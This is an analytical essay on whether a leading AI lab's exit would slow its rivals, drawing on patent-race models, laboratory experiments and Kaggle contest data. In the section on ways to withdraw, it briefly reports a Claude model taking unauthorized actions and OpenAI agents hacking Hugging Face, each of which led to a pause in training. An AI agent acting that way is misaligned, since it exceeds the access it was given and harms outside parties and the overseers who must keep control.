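# Does the Leading AI Lab Set the Pace for Its Rivals?

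## What it means for one AI lab to set the pace

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some leaders of these companies have publicly argued that development should go more slowly. The usual argument against one company slowing down alone is that its rivals would carry on, so stopping would achieve nothing.

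In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish "much less" than a coordinated pause. It "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that they think is missing. They also warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Later that summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and they too held that no lab could step back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone loses.

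People who make the argument seldom state its premise, that the rivals' speed does not depend on the lab that stops. But a leading lab may speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible and making them afraid of falling behind. This increase in the rivals' speed is the pacesetter effect. If it exists, a leader's exit slows the field by more than the loss of its own research would.

Several people close to the industry believe that a leading lab speeds up its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company in the lead can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The admission is awkward for his own company, which gives it some weight, but he did not estimate the size of the effect. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before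 writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). In it, he accused the company of having "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to copy, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. This is an insider's judgement, and he gives no measurements. It also concerns only what happened when Anthropic was present. Rivals may not slow down if a leading lab leaves, because they may keep the staff they have hired and the chips they have ordered.

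### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic leads narrowly, but the order changes with the test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model first of 74, with 65 points on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November with about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance.

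*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a similar figure for cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. So "the leader" here means a lab that is a few months ahead on most measures, with at least two others close enough to take its place.

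### Two channels and two opposing forces

A leader can speed up its rivals by showing them what is feasible. Most research ideas fail, and a lab that does not know which will work has to spread its money over many of them. When a competitor shows that one idea works, and roughly what it cost, other labs can drop the rest. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is an example. OpenAI had trained it, by rewarding correct answers, to reason at length before replying. Other labs had been experimenting with similar ideas, but o1 gave them good reason to invest heavily in them.

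A leading lab's model can show rivals that a capability can be built and also help them copy it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains part of its capability. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and the help that American models give to researchers. They argue that people who want to slow American labs should ask what the gap would look like after a slowdown, since Chinese labs that draw on American ones would slow as well.

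The other channel is competitive pressure, the fear of losing customers, staff, funding or power to a rival. A familiar example is Google's alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Amodei describes how this pressure works in hiring, though he is writing about safety. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. There is no obvious reason why the same job market would spread good practices between companies but not haste. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's conduct pushes others into both a race to the top and a race to move faster.

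This is in tension with the argument under test. The petition's signatories say that labs cannot stop because of "intense competitive pressure", which means that labs do respond to one another. If so, removing a competitor should change the pressure on the rest. The reply is that pressure in a crowded field is partly redundant. OpenAI faces pressure from Anthropic but also from Google, which is two points behind on the Intelligence Index, so losing Anthropic might leave OpenAI under nearly as much pressure as before. Signals are also partly redundant, since the second-placed lab may provide the next one a few months later. Both channels should matter more when the leader is far ahead or when few labs remain.

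A leader can also slow its rivals down. If it looks uncatchable, others may try less hard, which economists call a discouragement effect. For example, a mid-sized company that has been training its own large models at great expense and finds itself a year behind may decide to license the leader's model and spend the money elsewhere. If the leader then disappeared, the company would have a reason to start training again, so the leader's exit would speed up the company's own development.

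Gap-filling happens when rivals speed up after the leader leaves because its customers, staff or prize are now open to them. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the firms that pay for Claude would still need an AI model, and many would move to OpenAI or Google, which could spend the extra revenue on chips and on Anthropic's former researchers. Favaro and Clark's remark about inheriting the lead describes this kind of incentive.

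### The accounting

Call the leader's own share of the field's progress *s*, and set the pace of the whole field before the exit at 1. The other labs then contribute 1 − *s*. After the exit they slow by a fraction *d*, so that they deliver (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). If they speed up instead, *d* is negative. The field's loss is the difference between 1 and what remains:

loss = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*d*

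Dividing the loss by *s* gives the multiplier, *m*, which is above 1 when there is a pacesetter effect. The figures below are for a leader responsible for 30% of progress (*s* = 0.3) and are illustrations, not estimates.

| How the other labs respond | *d* | Field's loss of pace | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow by 40% | 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.93 |
| Slow by 10% | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| Carry on unchanged | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
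| Speed up by 10% | −0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Speed up by 43% | −0.43 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the others carry on as the slogan says, but the field still loses 30% of its pace because the departed lab was doing 30% of the work. Stopping has no effect on the field's pace only if the rivals speed up by *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 43% here and would be 11% for a smaller lab with *s* = 0.1. This objection doesn't apply to Favaro and Clark's version, which is mostly about who ends up in front. A field can slow down while a less careful company takes the lead, and whether the slowdown is worth the change in leader is a separate question from pace.

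People who say that the leader "sets the pace" may mean either of two claims. The weak claim is that *d* is above zero, so the field loses more than *s*. The strong claim is that *d* is above *s*, so the rivals slow by a larger fraction than the departed lab's share. If *s* is 0.3, a *d* of 0.01 would make the weak claim true, but it would raise the field's loss only from 30% to 30.7%, a difference too small to notice. The strong claim would require the remaining labs to slow by more than 30%, and the field would then lose more than 51% of its pace. People often use evidence for the weak claim to support the strong one.

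The formula adds up the labs' contributions, but labs often discover the same thing independently, and losing one of two discoverers slows the field little. So *s* should count only the progress that nobody else was about to make, which may be much less than the lab's share of chips, staff or revenue.

*d* is an average over rivals, who may move in opposite directions. Say the close competitors do 50% of the field's work and speed up by 10% to win the leader's customers, while distant followers do 20% and slow by 40% because they can no longer copy the leader. The speed-up adds 0.05 and the slowdown removes 0.08, so the field loses 0.33 in all and *m* is 1.1. The net effect is smaller than either response, and someone who cared only about the front of the field would get a different answer from someone who cared about the followers. *d* also includes non-commercial responses. Some advocates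 of a lone pause hope that it would alarm governments into regulating everyone, and if it did, the resulting slowdown would count towards *d*.

### Ways to withdraw

A lab can withdraw in several ways, which remove different influences on the pace of AI development. Closing down ends the lab's own work, its future signals to rivals and its competitive pressure on them. It also gives rivals the most opportunity to fill the gap, because the lab's customers, researchers and rented chips all become available at the same time.

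A lab that halts training but keeps selling its existing models stops producing new signals, but its products still compete. The pressure on rivals would fade only as they overtook those products. Most customers would stay for a while, so rivals would gain fewer of them, although researchers who wanted to build new models might well leave. The nearest real cases have been short and partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a halt to some of the company's reinforcement learning (training by reward), most of which had resumed by the time of the report on 1 September. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in its own reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

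Delaying a training run is milder still. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Eli Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, used its model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Their assessments differ because Amodei compares the delay with the gap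 between labs, while Lifland looks at how much it changes the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

A delay of this sort changes very little for rivals. They know the model is coming, and the current one is still on sale. If anything, a competitor a few months behind might see a chance to overtake the leader. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between runs, which outsiders can't easily determine.

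Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the delayed run, pushing back full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. The wait affects only the lab's own share, not either channel.

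Finally, a lab can train models without releasing them. Rivals then have no new product to compete with or distil, but they still learn what is feasible unless the lab also keeps its results secret. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Competitors could not buy the model at that point, but they now knew that such a model could be built. Because the lab's own work continues, withholding models may slow the public frontier without slowing the private one.

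Whichever of these forms an exit takes, rivals keep whatever they learned from past demonstrations such as o1 or the Mythos announcement, and lose only the signals still to come. Pressure can drop within weeks of a closure, but the loss of signals begins to slow rivals only when they have caught up with everything the leader had shown. If a second lab is a few months behind and ready to demonstrate the next capability itself, the loss might never slow them much. Even if Zarkesh is right that Anthropic accelerated the race, its departure might recover only a small part of the lost time.

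## Economic models of how rivals respond to a leader

Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled research competition as a patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it wins a prize. A standard question in this literature is how the number of rivals affects how much research each firm does. The answer gives the sign of *d*, the fraction by which the remaining labs slow after an exit. If firms do more research when they have more rivals, they slow down when one leaves, and *d* is positive. If they do less, the remaining firms speed up, and *d* is negative. The two classic models give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about when firms pay for their research.

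### Two patent races

In both models, each of several identical firms chooses a speed, *x*, which is its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. Past research doesn't change this chance, so a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than one that began yesterday. The discovery arrives at a rate equal to the sum of the speeds, and the average wait is 1 divided by that sum. *V* is the prize, *a* is the combined speed of a firm's rivals, *c*(*x*) is the cost of its own speed, and *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that comes later.

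In Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms pay as they go and stop paying as soon as anyone makes the discovery. Apart from a fixed cost of entry, a firm's expected profit is

profit = (*Vx* − *c*(*x*)) / (*a* + *x* + *r*)

Each firm spends more when it has more rivals. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, extended this model and explained why. A firm raises its speed until the cost of a little more speed equals the prize minus the value of staying in the race. When rivals work faster, staying in the race is worth less, so the firm gains more by finishing now.

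In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a firm pays the whole cost at the start, as if it were buying a laboratory of a certain size. It gets nothing back if someone else finishes first:

profit = *Vx* / (*a* + *x* + *r*) − *c*(*x*)

When a firm has many rivals, one of them will probably finish soon, so extra research capacity is less likely to earn anything and each firm buys less of it. The invention still comes sooner when more firms compete, because the additional firms more than make up for each firm's smaller capacity.

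In an example with a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.5 and a cost of *x*²/2 for speed *x*, one of three firms leaves the race. Before it leaves, each firm's speed solves (2*x* + 0.5)(1 − *x*) = *x*²/2 in the pay-as-you-go race and 2*x* + 0.5 = *x*(3*x* + 0.5)² in the up-front race. After it leaves, 2*x* becomes *x* and 3*x* becomes 2*x* in these equations.

| | Speed of each of three firms | Speed of each of two firms | Change in each survivor | Change in total speed | *d* | *m* |
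|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as you go | 0.839 | 0.768 | −8.5% | −39% | 0.085 | 1.17 |
| Pay up front | 0.427 | 0.469 | +9.8% | −27% | −0.098 | 0.80 |

The departing firm did a third of the research, so *s* is one third. When firms pay as they go, the field loses more than that third, so the weak claim holds. The strong claim fails because the survivors slow by far less than a third. When firms pay up front, gap-filling recovers only about a fifth of the lost work. The survivors would have to speed up by 50% to recover all of it. An exit therefore slows the field in both models, lengthening the average wait for the discovery by 64% when firms pay as they go and by 37% when they pay up front.

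These percentages depend on the numbers in the example. If the firms are more patient, with a discount rate of 0.1, the survivors slow by 14% when they pay as they go and speed up by about 8% when they pay up front. The number of firms matters more. In the pay-as-you-go race with the original discount rate, the survivors slow by less than 2% when a field of six shrinks to five, but by almost 20% when a field of two shrinks to one, because a firm with no rivals can take its time. If that firm is also very patient, with a discount rate of 0.05, it slows by 60%. That is more than its rival's half of the research, so the strong claim holds in this case.

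### When AI labs pay

AI labs pay some costs up front and others as they go. They or their cloud providers sign contracts for data centres and electricity years before anyone trains a model there, but a lab can hire researchers, rent extra chips or stop an experiment within months. If the firms in the example also split their costs this way, the survivors slow down after the exit when the up-front part is less than about a third of what each of the three firms expects to spend, and speed up when it is more. Chips and buildings probably account for more than a third of a frontier lab's costs, so this version of the example seems to favour gap-filling.

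But firms in Loury's model already know how many rivals they face when they decide how much to invest. If a leading AI lab closed next year, its rivals would already have contracts for the data centres they plan to use over the following two or three years. They could not easily cancel these, and they could not quickly build more because chips and power take time to get. During that period they could change only the adjustable part of their spending, and would do so as in the pay-as-you-go race. Any speed-up from up-front investment would come with the next round of contracts, so *d* could be positive at first and turn negative a few years later. Neither model includes this delay, because firms in both choose a speed once and keep it.

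A lab can also change the pace of its research without buying more compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a lab's compute as a pool that doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab divides the pool among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and the same chips can do all three. It can speed up its research by taking chips away from customers, and it can reverse that decision at any time. So research on chips bought long ago still resembles the pay-as-you-go race, because it costs the lab the revenue those chips could be earning now.

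The shared pool also makes it harder for rivals to fill the gap quickly. If Anthropic closed and half its customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would need chips to serve them. Until it could rent Anthropic's chips or install new ones, it would have to take some from research. The extra revenue would speed up OpenAI's research only after it had been spent on more hardware. This follows from the shared pool but is not one of Gan's results, since the labs in his model do not value customer revenue for its own sake.

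Cutting a lab's research effort also delays its results less than proportionally. Gan defines the takeoff period as the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In his calibration, this period lasts 18 months for a lab that puts half its compute into capability research and 22.1 months for a lab that puts in a quarter. The difference is small because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, and because in his model doubling research compute speeds up research by only about 41%. If rivals cut their research compute by 10% after an exit, they would therefore slow by only about 5% at any given moment, and *d* in the accounting should be the 5% figure.

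### Close races and distant followers

In the two classic models, no firm is ever ahead, because past research does not improve its chances of winning. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) gives firms a distance to cover, so one can lead another. The leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, subjects likewise worked hardest on average when tied and least when behind.

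Grossman and Shapiro found much the same in a simpler race, in which each of two firms must complete two steps. The leader outspends the follower. If the follower catches up, both increase their effort, because the former leader has more to lose and the former follower has more to win. When they simulated the race with many prizes, costs and discount rates, a firm that fell behind never increased its research. It usually cut back, and it was most likely to give up if fixed costs were large or the prize was small. But they also constructed an example in which the follower speeds up in response to the leader.

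So if a departing lab was level with its closest rival, that rival loses the competitor that made it work hardest and eases off, unless a third lab is just as close. If the departing lab was far ahead, its exit ends the discouragement effect, and if the remaining labs are close to each other, they speed up to compete and *d* is negative.

Grossman and Shapiro also modeled a leader whose only rival gives up after falling behind. Losing its competitor gives the leader a reason to slow down, but having just completed a step, it is closer to the prize, which gives it a reason to speed up. In their simulations, the leader sped up overall when the discount rate was high or when the cost of extra speed rose steeply. A lab that believes it is close to automating AI research might likewise speed up after its rivals give up.

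Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modeled industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart, and compared the results with British data. Competition is tougher when level firms are less able to collude to keep prices up. Tougher competition makes level firms do more research, because getting ahead lets them escape the price war, but makes laggards do less, because catching up would only bring them into it. In an example where one step of progress doubles productivity and a follower has a small chance of copying the leader for free, moving from full collusion to full price competition raises level firms' research by 47% and cuts laggards' research by 25%.

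The data cover 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. Patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. To check that competition was driving patenting and not the reverse, Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority, which changed competition for reasons other than patenting, and found a similar curve. This is good evidence that firms in a close race respond to competition differently from firms in a spread-out one. It is weaker evidence about exits, because the study measured competition by profit margins, and losing a lab would reduce competition in this sense only if the others could then charge more.

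Frontier AI in late 2026 looks more like the close race, because its top three labs are nearly level. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny lead can keep rivals out of the race, but that competition stays vigorous where a follower can leapfrog the leader. AI labs have overtaken one another repeatedly, so a lab that trails by three months has little reason to give up. Even a firm further behind may keep trying. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops the assumption that a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of success, and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind works harder to catch up. The discouragement effect is therefore most plausible for companies a year or more behind that must pay for large models out of limited funds. These companies do a small part of the field's work, so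 they would have to speed up a great deal to outweigh even a slight slowdown at the front.

### Learning from a rival's success

All of these models assume that everyone knows the invention is possible. In practice, labs often don't know, and they learn from one another. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which firms are unsure how hard the project is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm learns that it is behind and therefore less likely to win, but also that the project may be easier than it thought.

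Suppose a project costs 50 and pays 100 if it works, and a lab thinks it has a 40% chance of working. The expected revenue is 40, so the lab would expect to lose 10 and doesn't fund it. Then a rival shows that the project works. If the lab could still earn the full 100, it would fund the project and make a profit of 50. Being second usually pays less, though. If the rival's lead reduced the lab's revenue to 70, the lab would still go ahead and make 20. If it reduced the revenue to 45, the lab would stay out, even though it knew the project would work.

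The effect of the leader's exit depends on when it happens. If the leader leaves before its demonstration, the lab still sees a 40% chance of success and the project stays unfunded. If it leaves afterwards, the lab still knows the project works and no longer has to share the market, so its revenue rises from 70 back towards 100. The leader's exit therefore makes projects it has already shown to work more attractive to others.

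Losing the leader's later demonstrations may matter less than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, labs can often run a cheap trial. If a pilot costing 5 would reveal whether the project works, the lab expects to gain 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 15 by running it, and no longer needs the leader. It would pay up to 20 for such a pilot. The leader's signal is most valuable when no cheap trial exists because a method proves useful only at large scale. Second, labs disagree about a project's chances. A lab that put them at 55% would fund the project without any signal, and if it succeeded, the others would learn from the result. The remaining labs would therefore lose the most from the leader's exit if no other lab was willing to take big risks.

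Choi suggests that the mechanism may explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations. Presumably, a firm that reveals an intermediate success also encourages its rivals to keep trying.

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, combined the two forces in a race with two stages. The contestants do not know whether stage A is possible. If it is, stage B is possible too. When one of them completes stage A, the other learns that it can be done, which the authors call the encouragement effect, but also that it is behind, which they call the competition effect. Let *c* be the running cost of working, λ the rate at which a contestant completes a feasible stage A, and μ the rate at which it completes stage B. The leader keeps working if the prize is at least *c*/μ. The laggard needs a larger prize, at least

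(*c*/μ) × (1 + (2μ + *r*)/λ)

If the final stage takes two years on average and the discount rate is 0.1 a year, a laggard that needs about four months to match the leader's breakthrough stays in the race when the prize is at least 1.37 times the leader's minimum. A laggard that needs two years stays only if the prize is at least 3.2 times that minimum. If the leader then left, the 2μ in the formula would become μ, because the laggard would no longer have a rival in the final stage, and the thresholds would drop to 1.2 and 2.2. So for prizes between 2.2 and 3.2 times the minimum, the slow laggard gives up while the leader is present and starts again when it leaves. The fast laggard does this only for prizes between 1.2 and 1.37 times the minimum. Above these ranges, both laggards already work at the maximum effort the model allows, so the leader's exit doesn't affect them. Frontier labs can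 match each other within months and see an enormous prize, so in this model they would respond very little to a leader's exit.

After a leading lab exits, a year without a breakthrough is weaker evidence that none is possible, because one fewer lab is trying. Bimpikis and colleagues show that contestants who can see each other's results lose hope faster when nobody makes progress, because they see two sets of failures instead of one. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that, for given beliefs, firms tend to do more research when they have more rivals. But beliefs change at different rates depending on how many firms are trying, so firms with more rivals do not always do more research at every date. The remaining labs might therefore work more slowly at first than they did before the exit, but give up later.

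### Learning from a rival's exit

A rival's exit can be bad news for the firm that remains. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) model two firms that each hold private information about how promising a project is. Each sees only whether the other is still in the race, and takes its presence as a sign that its information is favorable. When one quits, the other works out what the quitter knew and lowers its own estimate. If it had planned to quit soon, it quits at once and regrets not having done so earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse".

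For example, suppose a firm pays 1 a year for a chance at a prize of 10. It should continue only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 10% a year. It believes the chance is 12%, partly because its rival is still trying. The rival gives up, the firm's estimate falls to 8%, and the firm gives up too. In this case *d* is 1. If the estimate had fallen only to 11%, the firm would have continued for a while, and the rival would have learned from this that it had probably quit too soon.

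Moscarini and Squintani illustrate simultaneous exits with the "fifth generation" computer programmes, which tried to build massively parallel hardware. Government and industry teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe began them around the mid-1980s and abandoned them in the early 1990s. The example fits the model but does not test it, because the machines' commercial failure was public and all the teams could have reached the same conclusion without learning from one another's exit.

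This mechanism works only if a firm's exit reveals doubt about the project, as when one drug company abandons an approach that others are also trying. A leading AI lab that closed for safety reasons would already have shown that its models worked and sold, so rivals would have no reason to think the technology less feasible. They might infer something about its dangers, since the leader sees its own models' behaviour first. But this would slow them only if they believed the leader was sincere and thought the danger applied to their own models. If a lab closed because it ran out of money, the closure would suggest that the business may not be profitable, which might frighten investors more than researchers.

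The model also covers only permanent exits. A firm that quits dismisses its team and cannot return, and everyone can see that it has left. According to the paper, competitors are unlikely to observe a temporary suspension. Rivals would therefore learn little from a short pause in training unless the lab announced it and gave its reasons.

### Races with a shared danger

Some recent models include a risk that AI development ends badly for every firm. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop. Advancing the frontier raises the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Because the speed is fixed, a firm's decision to stop can affect only how far the technology goes.

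A firm weighs the profit growth from further development against the chance of disaster. If another month of development raises its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, it continues whether or not its rival stops. If the chance of disaster is 4%, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains more from improving its technology when its rival's technology is better, so it has less reason to continue once its rival has stopped.

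When each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If one lab exits after this point, the other also stops, and *d* is 1. If it exits earlier, the other continues at the same speed, and *d* is 0.

The result depends on what the firms can see. If news of a stop arrives slowly, both firms can rationally keep racing until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time. The same is true if each strongly suspects that its rival would never stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that outsiders see a firm's internal models only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead in secret and makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Outsiders can easily see a lab close, but a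 halt in training is hard for them to verify, so it is less likely to lead others to stop.

The model also assumes that both firms agree on how large the danger is, but AI companies disagree about this. If the departing lab estimated the risk at 4%, a rival that estimated it at 2% would continue. The leader's exit could halt the field only if its rivals already shared its fears and were mainly waiting for another lab to stop.

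Gan models three labs racing through the takeoff period, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all. The labs finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a rule that bound them all to a common research share. Gan attributes most of this gap to the contest for the prize, which is the part left over after accounting for impatience and disregard for others' losses. However, he takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusts the labs' sensitivity to competition until they choose to go that fast. The result therefore shows how strong competitive pressure would have to be if labs are going that fast for these reasons.

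In Gan's model, if one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way towards it. That makes *d* positive, although he warns that the response depends on how the prize is structured and need not reinforce restraint. The effect of a lab's exit also depends on how danger is modelled. If the total danger does not grow with the number of labs, each lab races harder when there are more of them, so an exit would lead the rest to slow down. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as others join, so an exit could lead the rest to do more.

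*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also found that the number of competitors matters, but its teams choose how many precautions to skip rather than how much research to do. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If losing is as bad for a team as a disaster, and ability matters as much to winning as skipping precautions, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. In another version, each team knows only its own ability. If ability matters a lot to winning, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is then more likely to be an able team that did not need to skip precautions. A leader's exit could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous even if the other teams kept the same pace.

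### What decides the sign of *d*

The models disagree because they describe different situations, and most of the differences are ones that an observer of the AI industry could check.

| Condition | Rivals slow (*d* above 0) | Rivals speed up (*d* below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals can still change | Staff, experiments and the use of chips they already have | Data centres they have not yet ordered |
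| Position of the departing lab | Level with the survivors | So far ahead that they had held back |
| State of the next big idea | Unproven, expensive to test, and only the leader would have tried it | Already proved by the leader, with the market now open |
| Reason for the exit | Doubts or fears that rivals come to share | Reasons that rivals think do not apply to them |

The number of remaining labs affects the size of *d* more than its sign, and the response is likely to be largest when only one is left.

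Because the leader's margin in late 2026 is small and its rivals cannot quickly change how many chips they will have next year, the racing models suggest a small positive *d* at the front of the field in the first year or two, probably below 10%. After that, new investment could cancel or reverse it. The response of distant followers is harder to predict, because they lose a source of methods to copy but also a competitor that may have kept them out. The models produce a response larger than the leader's own share only in special cases, such as when a single patient lab survives, when a rival was already close to giving up, or when labs agree on the danger and can see one another stop.

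## Experiments and contests with a leader present or absent

The racing models predict that a competitor works hardest against a rival at its own level and eases off or gives up when it falls far behind. Economists have tested this in laboratory games and in real contests where a leader was present or visible only some of the time.

### Races in the laboratory

In *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, Zizzo (2002) had people play Harris and Vickers' race and found only limited support for the theory's predictions. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not become a monopoly as the gap widened, although the theory predicts that a discouraged follower will drop out. Level competitors invested more near the finish, but players generally invested more the further they had progressed, so rivalry may not have been the reason.

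Two experiments in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) fit the theory better. Each success moved a player's technology up one step, and the experimenters made competition tougher by cutting what two level players could earn. Level players then invested significantly more in research and trailing players invested less, especially when the game was due to end soon. The British patent data had shown a similar split, but here the experimenters set the level of competition themselves. They did not vary the number of rivals, so this is again weak evidence about exits.

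*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025) measures how effort varies with a player's position in a race. Kassab and Xie paired 94 people in Montreal for 470 races. In each round, a player bought zero, one or two research points for 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. If both players invested in a round, each received an extra point, which represented what firms learn from each other's work.

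In theory, two players who start level each buy two points a round and finish in six rounds. If one starts two points ahead, the other quits at once, the leader drops to one point a round, and the race takes 14 rounds. Real players were less extreme than the theory predicts. The table gives the average number of points they bought per round.

| | Behind | Ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long races (starting near 0 points) | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
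| Short races (starting near 8 points) | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.76 |

Trailing players kept investing, about half as much as level players, even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Trailing players seem to have learned that they were unlikely to win, since they invested less in the second half of the session whether the long or the short races came first. In the sessions that began with short races, their average investment fell from 0.97 to 0.59. Beginners may therefore keep investing in a race they are unlikely to win for longer than experienced competitors would.

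The closest comparison to a leader's exit in these races is between players who were level and players who were ahead. Players who were ahead invested 11% less than level players in the long races and 12% less in the short ones. As an estimate of *d*, that would be about 0.1, similar to the racing models' result for a close race. It may be too low for a two-firm industry, because a player who is ahead still has a rival behind to worry about, and too high where several close rivals remain.

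Players also invested 0.81 more, on a scale from zero to two, after a round in which both had gained the extra point. Kassab and Xie take this to mean that learning from a rival is a strong incentive. But part of the increase is probably habit, because the extra point appeared only when both players had just invested, and people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

Those races end when someone wins, but in a race with a series of prizes, as in AI, a lead can become permanent. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) found that one player eventually took a lasting lead in most of their repeated races. In theory, small changes in the set-up should have decided whether this happened, but players responded to such changes far less than predicted. In an earlier version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), they reported that investment was highest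 when rivals were close. They could explain this by assuming that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, without assuming that anyone enjoys beating a rival.

### Machine-learning contests with a visible top score

Kaggle is a website where companies post a dataset and a prize, and teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from the data. Each submission gets a score straight away, and a public leaderboard shows every team's scores but not its methods. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of these contests. The average contest had 894 teams, most with only one member, and a prize of about $30,000.

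Teams learn two things from a high score at the top of the leaderboard, much as firms do from a rival's breakthrough in Choi's model. If a team's best score is 0.84 and the top score jumps from 0.85 to 0.90, the team learns that the data allow a score of 0.90, but also that its present method will almost certainly lose. Lemus and Marshall estimate that an average submission costs a team about $171 in time and effort. At the average prize, another submission is worth making only if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than about 0.56 percentage points. The expected gain can rise above that threshold because the team now knows a higher score is possible, or fall below it because the team is so far behind.

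Overall, a higher top score discouraged teams slightly more than it encouraged them. After a submission that raised the top score by at least 0.01, the number of submissions fell by about 2% over the next twentieth of the contest, but teams that finished in the top ten made about 5% more submissions. Across all teams, being one standard deviation further behind the top score made a submission 2.8 percentage points more likely to be the team's last, compared with a baseline of about 6%, but this gap made almost no difference for the best-scoring quarter of teams.

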